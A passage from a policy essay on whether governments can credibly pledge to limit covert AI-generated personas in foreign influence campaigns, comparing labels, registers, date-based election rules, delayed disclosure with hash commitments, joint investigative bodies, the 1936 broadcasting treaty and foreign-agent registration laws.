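States would lose relatively little, since they could still create personas of shopkeepers and students. Brookings' *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) suggests that even governments that already use deepfakes may want limits on those that could disrupt health care.

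The United States made a related promise in 2014, when the White House disclosed that, after the backlash in Pakistan, the CIA had stopped using vaccination programmes as cover. Outsiders can't confirm that the agency has kept its word. The promise covered neither the Pentagon nor campaigns against vaccines, so it didn't rule out the Pentagon's use of fake Filipino personas to run such a campaign in 2020.

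A promise not to aim personas at foreign elections is harder to apply. Suppose the 500 personas that oppose the harbour lease are still posting a month before a national vote, and one of the main parties supports the lease. The sponsor can say that the personas are only discussing a harbour. Observers would have to prove what the sponsor intended, and the best evidence would be in its instructions to the operators.

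A rule based on dates would avoid much of this. A state could promise that none of its personas will discuss any political subject with people in another country during the 60 days before a national vote. Platforms' records and ad archives could show when the posts appeared and who saw them. The state could still use its personas to persuade people before the 60 days begin. A state that wants a particular party to win would also give up more than one that only wants to stop a lease.

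A promise to use no AI personas has the simplest wording but is the hardest to check. Even if investigators prove that the ministry runs Marta, the ministry can insist that an official typed every word, and text detectors make too many mistakes to settle the question. A ban on all state personas would be easier to check because investigators would not have to prove that a state used AI, but it would also stop intelligence officers from using false names to watch closed terrorist groups. An exception would let some of that work continue, but it would also give a cheating state an excuse for any private account that investigators found.

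### How likely is exposure?

All these promises to abstain depend on outsiders catching a breach. Suppose a state has promised to run no personas but secretly runs five networks, and investigators have an independent 20% chance of finding each network in a given year. The chance that they find none that year is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that they find at least one is about 67%.

To prove a breach, investigators must attribute a network to the state as well as find it. If they can attribute only half of the networks they find, each network has a 10% chance of being found and attributed in a given year. With five networks, the chance of at least one attributed discovery in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the state kept all five going for three years, the chance would rise to 79%.

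These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real rate of discovery. Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) reports that generative AI has made synthetic identities much faster to produce, while detection and attribution remain comparatively slow and costly, which suggests the rate could fall.

The assumption of independence also hides a lot:

| Situation | At least one discovery in a year | At least one attributed exposure |
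|---|---|---|
| Five independent networks | 67% | 41% |
| Five networks that investigators find all together or not at all | 20% | 10% |
| Detection has an even chance of working well (40% per network) or failing completely | 46% | 34% |

Networks often share a contractor, a server or an advertising account. If one mistake exposes them all, investigators still find one network a year on average, but they typically find nothing for several years and then all five at once. The third situation could arise if every network uses the same new model and nobody knows whether current detectors can recognise its accounts. In both situations, the probability of a year with no discoveries is higher than the simple calculation gives.

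A year with no attributed exposure is also weak evidence that a state has kept its promise. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a state is honest or runs the five independent networks, and that nobody falsely accuses honest states. After one such year, the observer should still put the chance of cheating at about 37%. After three, it falls to 17%. But if a cheating state would run only one careful network, the chance is still 42% after three years. The threat of exposure therefore deters large programmes much better than small ones.

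### Publishing old operations

A government that won't reveal its current operations could promise to publish its records of them after, say, ten years. Observers could easily check whether the records appeared on time, but it would be much harder to tell whether they were complete.

American history gives a reason for doubt. In 1989 the State Department published a volume in its official history series on relations with Iran in the early 1950s that left out the CIA's part in the 1953 coup. Historians protested, and in 1991 Congress passed a law requiring the series to be thorough and accurate. The department did not publish a volume on the coup until 2017.

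Cryptography could make such omissions easier to catch. Each January the government would write a list of its covert accounts, add a long random number and publish only the hash of the result. Nobody could work out the list from the hash. When the government released the list and the number ten years later, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that officials hadn't changed the list.

The list might have been incomplete from the start, but observers could check it against accounts that investigators exposed after the government published the hash. If platforms linked twelve accounts to the government during that year, and the January list included only five of those that already existed, the government would need to explain the omissions. A list that included every exposed account that existed in January would be quite good evidence of honesty, because officials couldn't have known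 then which accounts investigators would find.

Opening old files carries risks even for an honest government, because the files can reveal methods still in use and endanger local people who helped. The government would need to withhold some names, and a dishonest government could use the same exception to withhold whole operations.

### A joint body for complaints

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, charities and international institutions that would agree on standards of evidence and share warnings. For severe cross-border cases, they suggest an impartial multilateral body that would examine claims and publish verified reports. National regulators could then base their own penalties or sanctions on those reports.

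Suppose Tomas's government complains about Marta. The platform could give the body login records that it wouldn't publish, and an AI developer could provide the relevant drafts. If the records pointed to a contractor, the body could ask the ministry for the contract. The ministry might refuse or hand over a harmless-looking extract. The body couldn't force it to hand over the full contract, but it could report the refusal, which anyone could verify.

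Membership would require a state to give up some control over when its secrets become public, which governments have been reluctant to do. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026), which examines a possible treaty on foreign information manipulation, leaves decisions on attribution to each member state, but suggests shared guidance on how much evidence an accusation needs and how to prevent politically motivated accusations.

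Here is how the eight commitments compare:

| Commitment | What an observer checks | Who holds the evidence | How a state could cheat | What it gives up | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the sponsor on sites and ads | Notices and ad records | The public, ad archives, hosting companies | Vague notices, undeclared sites | The look of independence | Yes, for known sites |
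| Register accounts and contractors | Whether a discovered account is listed | The government, its contractors | Omissions, subcontractors | Contractors' privacy | In part |
| Sign official media | Signatures | The public | Leave covert material unsigned | Very little | Yes, for signed files only |
| No medics, aid workers or journalists | Biographies of exposed personas | Targets, platforms | Vague job titles, denial | A few useful disguises | A breach, once attributed |
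| None aimed at elections | Dates, audiences and topics | Platforms, ad archives | Claim to discuss another issue | Influence on foreign votes | A breach, if the rule uses dates |
| No AI personas | Attribution and use of AI | Platforms, AI developers, the state | Private models, hired firms | All such operations | Hardly at all |
| Publish past operations | Timing, and whether known accounts appear | The government | Omissions, excessive redaction | Old methods | In part, years later |
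| Joint investigations | Whether the state cooperates | The state, platforms, AI developers | Refusal, selective records | Control over its secrets | Cooperation, yes; honesty, in part |

### The broadcasting treaty of 1936

Governments have tried to limit propaganda by treaty before. A League of Nations treaty, the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), which delegates adopted in Geneva in September 1936, required each party to:

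- stop broadcasts from its territory that would incite people to threaten another party's internal order or security;
- ensure that its stations didn't incite war against another party;
- stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcasters knew, or ought to have known, were false, and correct any errors quickly;
- ensure that stations checked the accuracy of their news about international relations, especially in a crisis.

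The parties agreed to settle disputes through diplomacy and, if that failed, through arbitration or a court. They created no body to monitor broadcasts or inspect stations, and any party could leave on a year's notice.

Several of the governments that mattered most did not join the treaty. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reported that Italy had withdrawn its delegation and Hungary had withheld its signature. Germany and the United States also did not join. The Soviet Union signed with reservations but ratified only in the 1980s. Britain, France, India and Brazil were among the early parties, and the treaty took effect in April 1938, 17 months before the Second World War.

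During the war, Britain ran a radio station that pretended to broadcast secretly from inside Germany. Its star was an invented persona, a Prussian officer known as Der Chef. The treaty's main protections didn't cover Germany because it wasn't a party.

The United Nations Treaty Collection records how the treaty's membership later changed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union and several of its allies joined, but refused to let anyone take them to court without their consent. The Netherlands, France, Australia and the United Kingdom gave notice to leave between 1982 and 1985. France explained that its new broadcasting law seemed incompatible with the treaty. Liberia joined in 2005, and New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade still lists the treaty as in force.

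Radio broadcasts were mostly easier to attribute than personas are, because engineers could locate a transmitter. The treaty still achieved little, because it left out some of the main propagandists and relied on governments agreeing on which statements were false. Better attribution technology wouldn't fix either problem. A rule about who is speaking avoids the need to agree on what is false, since investigators can establish that Marta doesn't exist without deciding whether rents rose.

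### Registration laws and recent declarations

Some countries already require a version of the public register, but for other governments' agents. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 generally requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register, file their contracts and label what they distribute. Britain opened a similar scheme in July 2025, with stricter rules for work on behalf of Russia and Iran.

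Covert operators don't register as foreign agents, so registration laws matter mainly after an operation is discovered. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT with conspiring to violate the 1938 Foreign Agents Registration Act by secretly funding videos by American commentators. The prosecutors didn't have to prove that the videos were false or changed anyone's mind. But they can rarely arrest operators who stay abroad, and enforcement depends on who is in government. In February 2025 Attorney General Bondi limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

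Governments can also use registration laws against their critics. Russia has used its 2012 foreign-agent law to stigmatise independent media and human rights groups. A law that covers only people who act on a foreign government's instructions is much less open to this abuse than one that covers anyone who receives foreign money. Neither type of law requires a government to disclose the personas it runs abroad.

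Political declarations are easier to join. In 2023 Canada and the Netherlands launched a Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online, and the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Dozens of governments have endorsed the US declaration, which calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Those measures would be well suited to agents that run personas. But neither declaration provides for inspectors or sets a specific rule for invented people.

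Companies have also made pledges, including a 2024 accord against deceptive AI in elections. In a March 2026 letter to Adobe, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) called such voluntary efforts imperfect but among the only meaningful protections before that year's US elections.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

No government appears to have proposed an agreement specifically to limit its own AI personas. The closest published idea is the Synthetic Media Disclosure Agreement, which Sophie Kent, a cadet at the US Air Force Academy, proposed in Modern Diplomacy's *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation*. It would require a standard label on all AI-made content meant for the public. States would have to punish officials and contractors who distribute unlabeled content, and other states could apply diplomatic pressure, sanctions or tariffs to a government that failed to punish them.

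Making individual officials responsible is a strength of this plan, because a named person has more to lose than a ministry. But Kent says little about how anyone would verify compliance, and the label wouldn't identify who was behind a persona. If Marta's profile read "AI-generated", Tomas would know that she was artificial but not that a foreign ministry had sent her. A real person who used a chatbot to fix his spelling might need the same label.

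Among governments' plans, the Council of Europe's has gone furthest. *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (Council of Europe, 2026) records that in May 2026 its ministers asked for proposals to negotiate a legal instrument, possibly a framework convention, which would set broad duties and leave the details to each state. Such a treaty could be open to countries outside Europe and have a committee to oversee it. But the feasibility study focuses on helping members resist operations by others, and none of the treaty elements it lists would limit members' own personas.

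*Treaty-Following AI* takes a more technical approach, proposing that states build AI agents to obey the treaties they have signed. It argues that this could give other states a verifiable guarantee. For instance, an agent might refuse to pose as a medic even if its operator asked it to. Inspectors could perhaps test one such agent, but they would then have to confirm that the state was using that agent and had no others, which brings back the original asymmetry.

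### Do such pledges bind only the honest?

A sceptic would say that a pledge nobody can verify restrains only governments that would have behaved well without it. A British MP, Lieutenant-Commander Fletcher, raised a similar worry about the broadcasting treaty in July 1937, a month before Britain ratified it. He asked whether it would stop its members from answering propaganda from countries that hadn't joined (Hansard 1937). An unverifiable pledge could even help a government that cheats, which would get credit for signing and might face a more trusting audience.

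This objection is very strong against a promise to have no AI personas at all, but much weaker against promises to label official sites or to avoid posing as medics. Outsiders can check the labels every day, and exposing a single persona with a medic's biography would show that the state had broken its promise.

Defenders of norms also reply that a promise makes exposure more damaging. A government that has promised nothing can dismiss the discovery of a fake account or call it an ordinary part of modern conflict. After a promise, the same discovery proves that the government broke its word, and its allies and its own journalists can question it more easily. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, already want governments to weigh the loss of credibility before they use a deepfake, and a public promise would increase that loss. But it won't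 deter a government that has little credibility left or doesn't care about losing it, and Doppelganger has continued despite four years of exposure.

Domestic law is a better way to verify disclosure pledges, because compliance is much easier to check from inside a government. An auditor with a security clearance can read contracts, follow payments and question staff, so she has a reasonable chance of establishing that a command has no undeclared personas. If a parliament writes the pledge into a statute, she has a rule to enforce and officials have a legal reason to refuse orders to break it. Foreign governments would still have to trust her, and countries without independent auditors would benefit little.

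The remaining disagreement is about how much a state loses by keeping its promise. If mass personas achieve as little as most of the exposed networks did, a democracy can give them up without waiting for its rivals to do the same. If AI agents become much better at winning strangers' trust, a state will lose more by holding back, and an unverifiable promise will be harder to justify to the people who have to keep it.
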